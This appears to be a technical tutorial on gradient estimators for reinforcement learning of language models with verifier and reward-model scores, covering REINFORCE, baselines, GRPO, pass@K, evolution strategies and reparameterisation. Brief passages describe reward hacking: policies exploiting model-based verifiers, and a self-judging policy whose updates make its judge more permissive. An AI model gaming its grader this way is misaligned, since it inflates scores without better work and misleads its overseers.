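# Score-function and pathwise gradients for training and attacking language models with verifier and reward-model scores

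## Rewards, verifiers and where differentiation stops

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more common. Developers use this method late in a language model's training, once the model can already continue text fluently, to make its replies more useful or more often correct in mathematics and programming. Each adjustment needs a gradient, which is a list of how fast the average score would change if each of the model's parameters moved a little.

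Two standard methods produce that gradient. The score-function method needs only the scores, while the pathwise method needs the derivative of the score. For language models that derivative is often unavailable, for two reasons that are easily confused. A program that compares two strings isn't differentiable. A neural network that grades replies is, but its derivative usually doesn't reach the model during training.

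### The policy and its objective

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the draw lands on a special end-of-sequence token. In reinforcement learning a *policy* is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the action is the next token. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the prompt as $x$, the reply as $y$ and the policy with parameters $\theta$ as $\pi_\theta$. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

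$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The grader assigns the finished reply a reward $R(x, y)$. Tokens along the way earn nothing in the standard set-up; the whole reward arrives with the last one. Training tries to raise the average reward over the prompts in some collection and over the replies that the policy gives to them. If prompt $x$ comes up with probability $p(x)$, that average is

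$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

An average weighted by probabilities in this way is called an expectation, with the symbol $\mathbb{E}$, and $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward.

Suppose, for example, that the only prompt is "What is 3/8 + 1/8?" and the policy has three possible replies: "1/2" with probability 0.5, "1/4" (the result of adding the denominators too) with probability 0.3, and "0.5" with probability 0.2. If a checker gives 1 to the exact string "1/2" and 0 to anything else, the expected reward is 0.5. Moving 0.01 of probability from "1/4" to "1/2" raises it to 0.51. The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ gives the rate at which the expected reward $J$ changes with each parameter, and it points in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. Training takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process with new replies. A real policy has too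 many possible replies to sum over, so the trainer must estimate the gradient from a sample.

The score-function estimator multiplies the gradient of each sampled reply's log-probability by that reply's reward and averages the results. The pathwise estimator writes each sample as a differentiable function of the parameters and noise that doesn't depend on them, then differentiates the reward through the sample to the parameters.

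The score-function formula holds whenever the policy's probabilities are differentiable in $\theta$, and the reward itself need not be differentiable or even continuous (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026, *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*). Its estimates have high variance because it uses the reward's value but not its gradient. Pathwise estimates typically have lower variance, but they need a derivative at every step between the parameters and the reward.

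### Learned rewards, verifiable rewards and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, a neural network trained on judgements of earlier replies to output a score. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for post-training the Llama 3.1 models, kept the usual objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The function returned 10 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it extracted the final number in the reply and compared it with the answer key. For instructions with checkable constraints, each constraint template had its own test. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1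 with making the approach popular.

Usage of the term has since loosened. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve it for answer checkers, rules and executable tests, as opposed to learned reward models. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply it to scores from a language model they trained to compare replies with reference answers. So calling a reward "verifiable" doesn't reliably show whether it has a derivative.

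Trainers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, whichever grader they use. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. If the starting model had given "1/2" and "1/4" probability 0.4 each and "0.5" probability 0.2, the policy in the toy case would stand at a divergence of about 0.025. Training then maximises $J(\theta)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL, with $\beta$ set by hand.

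The penalty exists because graders are imperfect, and a policy that has moved far from its start may have found replies that score well for bad reasons. When the *Tulu 3* researchers lowered $\beta$, the policy moved further and its average over all their evaluations typically fell, although one comparison went the other way. On the two mathematics sets, moving further did not reliably increase reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that nobody can compute the exact divergence over whole replies, so trainers estimate it from samples and add it to the reward or to the loss. Some of these configurations give biased gradients and unstable training. Some methods omit the penalty. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) sets $\beta$ to zero, and Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, found no need for the penalty in a model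 that generates continuous vectors. The penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so a trainer can estimate it without differentiating the grader.

### The chosen token

In the earlier fraction question, the sampling program draws a number between 0 and 1. It replies "1/2" if the number is below 0.5, "1/4" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "0.5" if it is higher. With the draw fixed at 0.37, the reply is "1/2" and the exact-match checker returns 1. If a small parameter change raises the probability of "1/2" to 0.51 and lowers that of "1/4" to 0.29, the same draw still gives "1/2" and a reward of 1. The derivative of the reward is zero for this draw and for almost every other draw. But the expected reward rises by 0.01, entirely because draws between 0.50 and 0.51 now give "1/2" instead of "1/4". Derivatives taken with the draw fixed miss this increase because they don't account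 for jumps from one reply to another.

Put a reward model in the checker's place. Suppose it scores "1/2" at 2.0, "0.5" at 1.9 and "1/4" at −1.0. The same nudge lifts the expected reward from 1.08 to 1.11. But the draw of 0.37 still produces "1/2", and "1/2" still scores 2.0. The reward model may be differentiable from end to end; the pathwise derivative is zero all the same, because the break comes before the grader. **A fully differentiable reward model gives no pathwise gradient to a policy that emits discrete tokens.**

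A reward model has a derivative, but that derivative does not reach the policy. The model first uses each token's ID number to look up a row of numbers, the token's embedding, and everything after the lookup is smooth arithmetic. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that neural-network software uses, can therefore compute in a single pass how the score of 2.0 would change if the embedding of the final "2" in "1/2" shifted slightly in any direction. However, the policy outputs an ID, which cannot change by an infinitesimal amount, and a slightly shifted embedding corresponds to no token in the vocabulary.

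Asadulaev and colleagues trace the chain of computation inside the policy. A hidden layer produces the token scores, the policy samples a token, and the token's embedding feeds the next step. Only the sampling step lacks a derivative, but it occurs at every position, so differentiation is blocked at a thousand points in a thousand-token reply. *NeuroMAS* (2026) states the usual consequence, which is to optimise whole sampled texts by their scores without differentiating through the tokens.

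To use the reward model's gradient anyway, researchers must replace the discrete tokens with something continuous. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, score the reply the policy wrote, but differentiate as if the reward model had received a probability-weighted average of all the embeddings in its table. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) moves a continuous representation of the reply in the direction that increases the reward and converts it to tokens only at the end. Both methods produce a usable direction, but neither direction is the gradient of $J$ for the policy as it samples, so Hu and colleagues call theirs a surrogate.

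Han and colleagues avoid most of the breaks by using ELF, an unusual language model that refines continuous embeddings over many steps and decodes them into tokens only at the last step. That decoding is still a break, and the verifier that follows it returns only 0 or 1. They therefore train a critic, a network that predicts from the unfinished embeddings whether the verifier will accept the result, and differentiate the critic instead.

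### The grader

That verifier would block the gradient even if tokens were continuous. A function of text has no derivative, because no string lies a tiny distance from "1/2". A derivative requires the input to be a real number or vector. Suppose a checker reads the answer as a number and accepts anything within 0.001 of one half. Its output is 1 inside that range and 0 outside it. The derivative is therefore zero except at the two edges, where it does not exist, which mathematicians describe as zero almost everywhere.

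Asadulaev and colleagues state that the pathwise estimator requires a reward that is differentiable "almost everywhere". A step function meets this requirement but yields a gradient estimate of zero, so in practice the reward must also have no jumps.

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare a reply with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and test it against a reference, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. In the fraction example, a string matcher gives "0.5" a zero and a symbolic checker gives it full marks, so the same policy has an expected reward of 0.5 under the first and 0.7 under the second. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such wrong rejections to ordinary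 words in the reply or the reference answer.

Execution-based checkers run the reply. A unit-test suite runs a generated program on inputs with known outputs. A proof checker such as Lean is stricter. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Lean turns the model's proof commands into a formal proof term, which a small trusted kernel checks. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but, as Gupta and Joshi note, it does not check whether that statement captures the intended problem.

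Many of these graders can give finer feedback than pass or fail. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual proof commands as well as the finished proof. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge each item on a checklist. A reply that has the required three bullet points and mentions Paris, but uses a forbidden word, earns 2/3. Su and colleagues also try a rule-based score that measures overlap between the reply and the reference answer. These finer scores help the score-function estimator because they separate replies that would otherwise tie at zero. They don't help the pathwise estimator, because they still change only in jumps and the gradient between jumps is zero. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) contrasts the continuous scores of reward models with the discrete scores of verifiers. That is a fair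 description of typical outputs but a bad test of differentiability, which depends on how the score is computed.

Rules also can't check every answer. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had single-term numerical answers that rules could check. For questions across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. Researchers therefore also use judges, which are language models that give a verdict on a reply. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on fixed test sets but easier for a policy to exploit.

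Whether a neural-network judge's verdict has a derivative depends on how the trainer reads it. Dash and colleagues sample several outputs from the judge, parse each into yes or no, and return 1 if the share of yeses passes a threshold. Sampling and thresholding each destroy the slope. Su and colleagues instead have the judge output only 0 or 1, and use the probability behind that token as the reward. If the judge puts nearly all its probability on those two tokens, this reward amounts to the probability of a "1". That probability varies smoothly with the judge's input embeddings, but it can still be very flat. The derivative of a two-way probability $p$ with respect to the score behind it is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 when the judge gives one answer a probability of 99.9%.

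Some judges return prose instead of a number. The "textual gradients" used in automatic prompt optimisation are written feedback of this kind, not derivatives. Experiments in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the gradient analogy does not explain how these methods behave.

### Access

A reward model can be differentiable even when a trainer has no way to compute its gradient. If a company offers the model only through an API that accepts text and returns a score, the trainer cannot submit a slightly shifted embedding or backpropagate through the weights. A trainer who can download the weights can compute the gradient, even though the function is the same.

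Tokenisers cause a less obvious version of the problem. A tokeniser cuts text into tokens and numbers them, and different model families use different tokenisers. The surrogate of Hu and colleagues averages the reward model's embeddings using the policy's probabilities, so entry 5,000 in the policy's vocabulary has to be the same token as row 5,000 of the reward model's table. They therefore pair each policy with a reward model whose token IDs match, a Qwen policy with a Qwen-based reward model and a Llama policy with a Llama-based one. With a mismatched pair, the trainer can still get a score by converting the reply to plain text and tokenising it again for the reward model, but this loses the simple link between the two vocabularies that the averaging needs.

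Human raters are the extreme case, because a person can rate "1/2" above "1/4" but software can't backpropagate through the person. A reward model trained on the ratings has a derivative, but the model only approximates the raters' judgments, so its derivative may be wrong in directions that the ratings never covered.

A trainer may also ignore an available derivative. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) divides methods into those that only query scalar rewards and those that backpropagate through the reward model. By this division, a reward is black-box when the trainer uses only its value, even if the reward is differentiable.

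### Common graders compared

The table considers each grader on its own and assumes full access wherever possible. Even when a grader's score is differentiable with respect to its input embeddings, differentiation stops at the policy's sampled tokens.

| Grader | What it returns | Derivative, and with respect to what | Zero almost everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer checker | Usually 0 or 1 | None with respect to text; defined with respect to the answer if the check treats it as a real number | Yes |
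| Unit tests | 0 or 1, or the share of tests passed | None with respect to the program's text | Not defined on text; the score changes only in jumps |
| Proof checker | Accept or reject, sometimes with a result for each proof command | None with respect to the proof's text | Not defined on text; the verdict changes only in jumps |
| Scalar reward model | A real number | Exists with respect to its input embeddings and its own weights | No |
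| Judge that writes a verdict | Text, which a program parses into 0 or 1 or a grade | None through the sampled or thresholded verdict | Yes, with respect to the judge's input embeddings and for a fixed draw |
| Judge read through its token probabilities | A number between 0 and 1 | Exists with respect to the judge's input embeddings, given any text the judge wrote before its verdict | No, but close to zero when the judge is nearly certain |
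| Probability of a known reference answer | A probability or its logarithm | Exists with respect to the policy's own weights, for a fixed chain of reasoning | No |
| Human rating | A grade or a preference | None that anyone can compute | Not applicable |

The reference-answer row differs from the others because its reward comes from the policy itself. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability the policy then assigns to the known answer. For the fraction question, the trainer would let the policy work through the sum and then read off the probability of "1/2", without sampling an answer. The gradient has two terms. One is an ordinary derivative, much like that of supervised training, which makes the known answer more probable after the given reasoning. The other is a score-function term for the reasoning, whose tokens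 the policy samples.

A reward that depends on the policy's own weights can also rise without the replies getting better. Dash and colleagues describe this for a policy that serves as its own judge, where an update meant to improve the replies can instead make the judge more permissive.

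## Theory of the score-function estimator

Sampling a token blocks the reward's derivative, but the policy's probabilities still vary smoothly with its parameters, and the score-function estimator differentiates those instead.

### The log-derivative identity

For a single prompt, left out of the notation, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is

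$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y).$$

This sum runs over every possible reply. A trainer can't estimate it by sampling replies as it stands, because its terms lack the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ that would make it an average. The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies that factor. Since $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla \pi_\theta(y) / \pi_\theta(y)$, we can replace $\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$ with $\pi_\theta(y)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$:

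$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The trainer samples $N$ replies, grades them, and averages $R(y_i)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$. Statisticians call $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ the *score*, which is unrelated to the grader's score. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes reply $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move along it. The estimator does not use the derivative of $R$, so a verifier that returns 0 or 1 is enough. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that ordinary backpropagation software can do the computation. The program multiplies the reply's log-probability by the reward, treats the reward as a constant, and differentiates the product.

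*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) traces the score-function estimator to several groups in the 1960s, one of which worked on nuclear reactor design. Peter Glynn derived it again in papers from 1987 and 1990, as part of research on queues and similar systems, where researchers called it the "likelihood-ratio method". Ronald Williams developed it for reinforcement learning in 1992 as REINFORCE.

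An estimator is unbiased if its average over many draws equals the true gradient. The derivation above moves the gradient inside the sum, which needs justification. For this step, Mohamed and colleagues require that the probabilities be continuously differentiable in the parameters, that the product of reward and probability be differentiable and have a finite total, and that the gradient terms have a bound whose total is finite. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many replies, so it meets these conditions.

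The set of possible samples also must not change with the parameters. In their counterexample, a program draws a number uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, and the reward is the number itself. The average reward is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $1/2$. The estimator averages $-1/2$ because it doesn't account for the larger numbers that become possible as $\theta$ grows. A softmax, the function that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, gives every token some probability, so the problem doesn't arise unless the sampling program discards unlikely tokens.

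In practice, the estimator also requires that the replies come from the policy whose gradient the trainer wants and that the reward be a fixed function of the reply. If the reward also depends on $\theta$, as the reference-answer reward does, the product rule adds a second term, the average of $\nabla R$.

### One logit and a rare success

A simple example is a policy with one parameter, a logit $z$, which can be any real number. The policy converts $z$ into a probability of success, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected reward is $p$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.01$.

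The score is $1-p$ after a success and $-p$ after a failure. Multiplying it by the reward gives a single-reply estimate that equals $1-p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. The estimate's mean is $p(1-p)$, the true gradient, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times that gradient.

The ratio of the estimate's standard deviation to the true gradient is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 9.95 at $p=0.01$. At $p=0.01$, on average 99 replies in 100 give an estimate of zero, and the other gives 0.99, which is 100 times the true value. Averaging over $N$ replies divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$, so the trainer needs 99 replies to reduce it to the size of the gradient and 9,900 to reduce it to a tenth of the gradient. With eight replies per prompt, about 92% of the groups ($0.99^8$) contain no success.

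Rescaling the gradient doesn't remove this noise. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with one logit per reply. They use the natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. Their sampled version divides each reward by the reply's probability, so a correct reply with probability 0.01 contributes 100 to the sum.

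They also study momentum, a running average of past gradients. With exact gradients, more momentum always speeds up training, up to a limit that prevents overshooting. With sampled gradients and fixed momentum, the expected benefit shrinks faster than the noise as the learning rate falls. Raising the momentum as the learning rate falls preserves the benefit. In a run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, more momentum than usual raised mean validation accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

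### Baselines

Scores average to zero. The probabilities always sum to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A trainer can therefore subtract any constant $b$, called the baseline, from the reward without changing the average gradient. Subtracting it changes the variance, however. In the one-logit example, a success now contributes $(1-b)(1-p)$ and a failure contributes $bp$, so the variance is $p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$.

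The usual baseline is the average reward, here $b=p$, and Schulman and colleagues write that it generally reduces variance substantially. At $p=0.5$, every reply returns the true gradient of 0.25: a success gives $0.5 \times 0.5$ and a failure gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)$. At $p=0.01$, the baseline hardly helps because the average reward is already close to zero. Subtracting it lowers the ratio of noise to gradient from 9.95 to 9.85.

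The baseline $b=1-p$ is a better choice, since the variance formula then gives zero at every $p$, even at 0.01. But the trainer would need to know $p$, which is enough to compute the gradient directly. The variance vanishes because there are only two outcomes, so making failure less likely is the same as making success more likely, and a failure carries as much information as a success. A failed reply from a real policy rules out one wrong answer among a huge number. With three or more possible replies, each with its own logit, no two scores are collinear, and no constant baseline can make the estimates agree unless all the rewards are equal.

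### Leave-one-out and group normalisation

Since nobody knows the average reward for a prompt in advance, trainers estimate it from a group of replies to that prompt. The leave-one-out baseline for reply $i$ is the average reward of the *other* replies in the group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

The resulting weight $A_i$ is the reply's advantage. The baseline excludes $R_i$ so that it does not depend on reply $i$. Its contribution to the gradient therefore averages to zero, and the gradient estimate is unbiased.

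In the one-logit example with a leave-one-out baseline, a group of $N$ replies with $s$ successes gives a gradient estimate of $s(N-s)/(N(N-1))$, which is the standard unbiased estimate of $p(1-p)$. One success in eight gives 0.125, while eight failures or eight successes give 0. At $p=0.01$, the noise for a group of eight is about 3.5 times the gradient, almost the same as with no baseline. At $p=0.5$, the leave-one-out baseline reduces the noise from 0.35 to 0.19 times the gradient. A fixed baseline of 0.5 would remove the noise entirely there, but leave-one-out doesn't because the average it uses is itself a noisy estimate.

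Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is nearly harmless because including a reply in its own baseline multiplies the expected gradient by $(N-1)/N$. This factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it. The division changes the expected gradient by an amount that depends on how often the policy succeeds on each prompt.

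Here is what happens to a group of eight with one success:

| Weighting | Weight on the success | Weight on each failure | Effect on the expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 | None |
| Fixed baseline $b$ | $1-b$ | $-b$ | None |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −0.143 | None |
| Whole-group average | 0.875 | −0.125 | Shrinks it to 7/8 on every prompt |
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.378 | Multiplies it by a factor that varies with $p$ |

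*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that, with large groups, GRPO's average update is instead the gradient of $2\arcsin(\sqrt{p})$. This function increases with $p$, so on a single prompt the update has the same direction as the gradient of $p$ and only the step size differs. But a policy shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, and changing the weight on each prompt can change the direction of the combined step.

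Their result applies to replies sampled from the current model and doesn't account for GRPO's clipping. When a trainer reuses a batch for several updates, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and limits the effect of ratios far from 1. This clipping is a further source of bias.

### Metrics on a group: pass@K

The same chain rule handles rewards that belong to a group of replies. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent replies is correct. If one reply succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

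$$\text{pass@}K = 1-(1-p)^K, \qquad \nabla\,\text{pass@}K = K(1-p)^{K-1}\,\nabla p.$$

The trainer already estimates the gradient of $p$, so the only change is a multiplier, which is large when the other $K-1$ replies would probably all fail and close to zero when at least one of them would probably succeed.

The multiplier depends on the unknown $p$, so the trainer has to estimate it too. Estimating both factors from the same replies would bias their product. Thrampoulidis and colleagues avoid this with the leave-one-out trick. For each correct reply, they compute the chance that $K-1$ replies drawn from the rest of the group are all wrong. In a group of eight with $K=4$, if only one reply is correct, the other seven are wrong and the chance is 1. With two correct replies, it falls to $20/35$, about 0.57. With six correct replies, only two are wrong, so any three of the others must include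 a correct one and the whole group contributes nothing.

GRPO and pass@K both amount to multiplying the gradient on each prompt by a function of $p$. For the one-logit policy the multipliers are as follows:

| Success probability | Leave-one-out | GRPO, groups of eight | GRPO, very large groups | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
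| 0.9 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.0000008 |

GRPO gives extra weight to very easy prompts as well as very hard ones, though the effect is mild in groups of eight. Pass@8 gives almost no weight to prompts that the policy solves half the time. Leave-one-out, GRPO and the pass@K weights all give a zero gradient estimate for a group that contains only failures, so reweighting doesn't help when the policy samples no successes.

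### Long replies

A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its score, the gradient of that log-probability, is also a sum with one term per token. The estimator multiplies every term by the same reward. GRPO, for instance, gives every token in a reply the same advantage.

Suppose the reply in the example is extended to a thousand tokens and the last token decides success, with $p=0.5$ and a baseline of 0.5. The other 999 tokens are filler. Each is an even choice between two words, has its own logit, and has no effect on the reward. Every reply pushes the deciding logit by exactly $+0.25$. Each filler logit also gets a push of 0.25, upwards or downwards at random, because its score is $\pm 0.5$ and the reward minus the baseline is $\pm 0.5$. The deciding token therefore can't be identified from a single reply. The random pushes add up to a vector about 32 times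 as long as the true gradient, and it takes about a thousand replies to average them down to the gradient's size.

The variance here grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, find nearly the same rate for policies in general, assuming the reward is only weakly correlated with any one action. Mohamed and colleagues show that the variance grows quadratically when the reward is itself a sum with one term per sampled variable, because longer samples then make both factors noisier.

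A 0/1 reward also carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits on average when one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

Schulman and colleagues give two general ways to reduce the noise. The first is to multiply each choice's score only by rewards that the choice could have influenced. This removes a lot of noise in a game that gives rewards throughout play. It doesn't help when a reply gets one reward at the end, because every token comes before that reward. Rewarding intermediate steps, as the Lean work described earlier does for individual proof commands, makes the method useful again.

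The second remedy is a baseline, which can depend on anything the token doesn't influence, including the prompt and all earlier tokens. A network that predicts the final reward from a partial reply can serve as the baseline. It doesn't change the expected gradient, however bad its predictions are, but it reduces variance only if they are good.

### Evolution strategies

The log-derivative identity holds for any random draw, so a trainer can randomise the model's weights instead of its tokens. Evolution strategies do this. The trainer makes a population of copies of the model, adds Gaussian noise $\sigma\epsilon$ to the weights $\theta$ of each copy, and measures the reward $F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)$ that each one earns. The score of a Gaussian with respect to its mean is $\epsilon/\sigma$, and the identity becomes

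$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right].$$

The update is an average of the noise vectors, weighted by reward. Computing it doesn't require differentiating the policy, so the trainer saves the memory that backpropagation would need, and the perturbed copies can pick the most probable token every time. The left-hand side is the gradient of the average of $J$ over nearby weights, which approaches the gradient of $J$ itself only as $\sigma$ shrinks.

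On the one-logit policy, evolution strategies give a noisier estimate than the ordinary estimator. At $p=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the estimate from one perturbed copy of the policy and one reply has a standard deviation of about a hundred times the gradient, compared with ten times for the ordinary estimator. The argument for evolution strategies applies to long sequences. Salimans and colleagues note that the score of the weight noise doesn't depend on how many steps the policy takes, so the variance doesn't grow with length the way it does when the noise is in the actions.

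The error of a gradient estimated from random directions grows with the number of weights, and language models have billions. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate this error for one weight matrix, assuming that the reward is roughly linear nearby. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the mean squared error from one random direction is about 16.8 million times the squared length of the gradient. But Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty depends on how many directions affect the reward, so a model can have many redundant parameters without the problem getting harder.

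Early results on language models suggest they were at least partly right. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters, using a population of only 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%.

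One difficulty is that giving every copy of the model its own full set of noise takes a lot of memory and computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each noise matrix from two much smaller matrices. The score of this noise has no usable formula, so EGGROLL uses the Gaussian score instead. Kaya and Hashemi show that this substitution changes the expected update. They construct a case in which it moves the weights away from an optimum, although the update is exact on quadratic objectives.

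Kaya and Hashemi also use the leave-one-out baseline. EGGROLL tests each direction twice, once forwards and once backwards, whereas they test it once and subtract the average reward of the other copies. With equal training time, their version did significantly better in eleven of fourteen comparisons and significantly worse in none.

The advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO looks much smaller in a more careful comparison than it did on Countdown. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, GRPO raised average pass@1 over four mathematics sets from 47.7% to 52.9%, while evolution strategies raised it to 49.9%. Evolution strategies did better on pass@32, raising it from 77.4% to 78.9%, compared with 78.0% for GRPO.

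The contrast was clearer on three models trained on easier school problems. GRPO ended below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@32 on all three models, but on the largest, which has seven billion parameters, the gain was 0.1 points and average pass@1 fell from 60.1% to 59.6%.

Ba and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Copies of the model with different weights succeed on different prompts, which helps when only one success is needed. If two copies succeed on a prompt with probabilities 0 and 1, one of them always answers correctly, whereas two samples from a single policy with $p=0.5$ include a correct answer only 75% of the time. But training produces a single model, and their proof that this model keeps the benefit assumes that it succeeds about as often as the reward-weighted mixture of copies.

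## Theory of the pathwise estimator and of soft tokens

The score-function estimator uses only the reward's value at each sample, not its derivative. If the sample is continuous and the reward is a smooth function of it, the derivative shows which way to move the sample to increase the reward. The pathwise estimator uses this derivative to calculate how a small change in the parameters changes the sample and therefore the reward.

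### Reparameterisation

Suppose a program draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It can do this by drawing $\epsilon$ from the standard normal distribution and returning $x = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. The only random quantity is then $\epsilon$, whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameters. With $\epsilon$ held at 0.4 and $\sigma = 1$, raising $\mu$ from 1 to 1.01 moves $x$ from 1.4 to 1.41. If the reward is $x^2$, it rises from 1.96 to about 1.988. That is about 2.8 per unit of $\mu$, which matches the derivative $2x$ at $x=1.4$.

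In general, write the sample as $x = g(\epsilon, \theta)$ and the reward as $f(x)$. The average over $x$ is then an average over $\epsilon$, and the gradient can move inside it:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[f(x)] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[f(g(\epsilon,\theta))] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[f'(x)\,\frac{\partial g(\epsilon,\theta)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

For the normal distribution, $\partial g/\partial\mu$ is 1 and $\partial g/\partial\sigma$ is $\epsilon$. The trainer draws values of $\epsilon$, backpropagates from the reward to the parameters for each, and averages the gradients. Mohamed and colleagues trace the method to Ho and Cao, who published it in 1983 as "infinitesimal perturbation analysis". Machine-learning researchers mostly call it the reparameterisation trick.

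The pathwise estimator works for the uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$, where the score-function estimator failed. The program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns $x = \theta u$. If the reward is $x$ itself, the gradient estimate is the derivative of $x$ with respect to $\theta$, which is $u$. Its average is $1/2$, the correct gradient.

Some continuous distributions have no convenient formula for $g$. Jankowiak and Obermeyer (2018), in *Pathwise Derivatives Beyond the Reparameterization Trick*, handle the gamma and beta distributions by a different route. Let $F_\theta(x)$ be the probability of drawing a value below $x$. If $\theta$ moves and the sample keeps its rank, so that $F_\theta(x)$ stays constant, then the sample has to move at the rate

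$$\frac{dx}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial F_\theta(x)/\partial\theta}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

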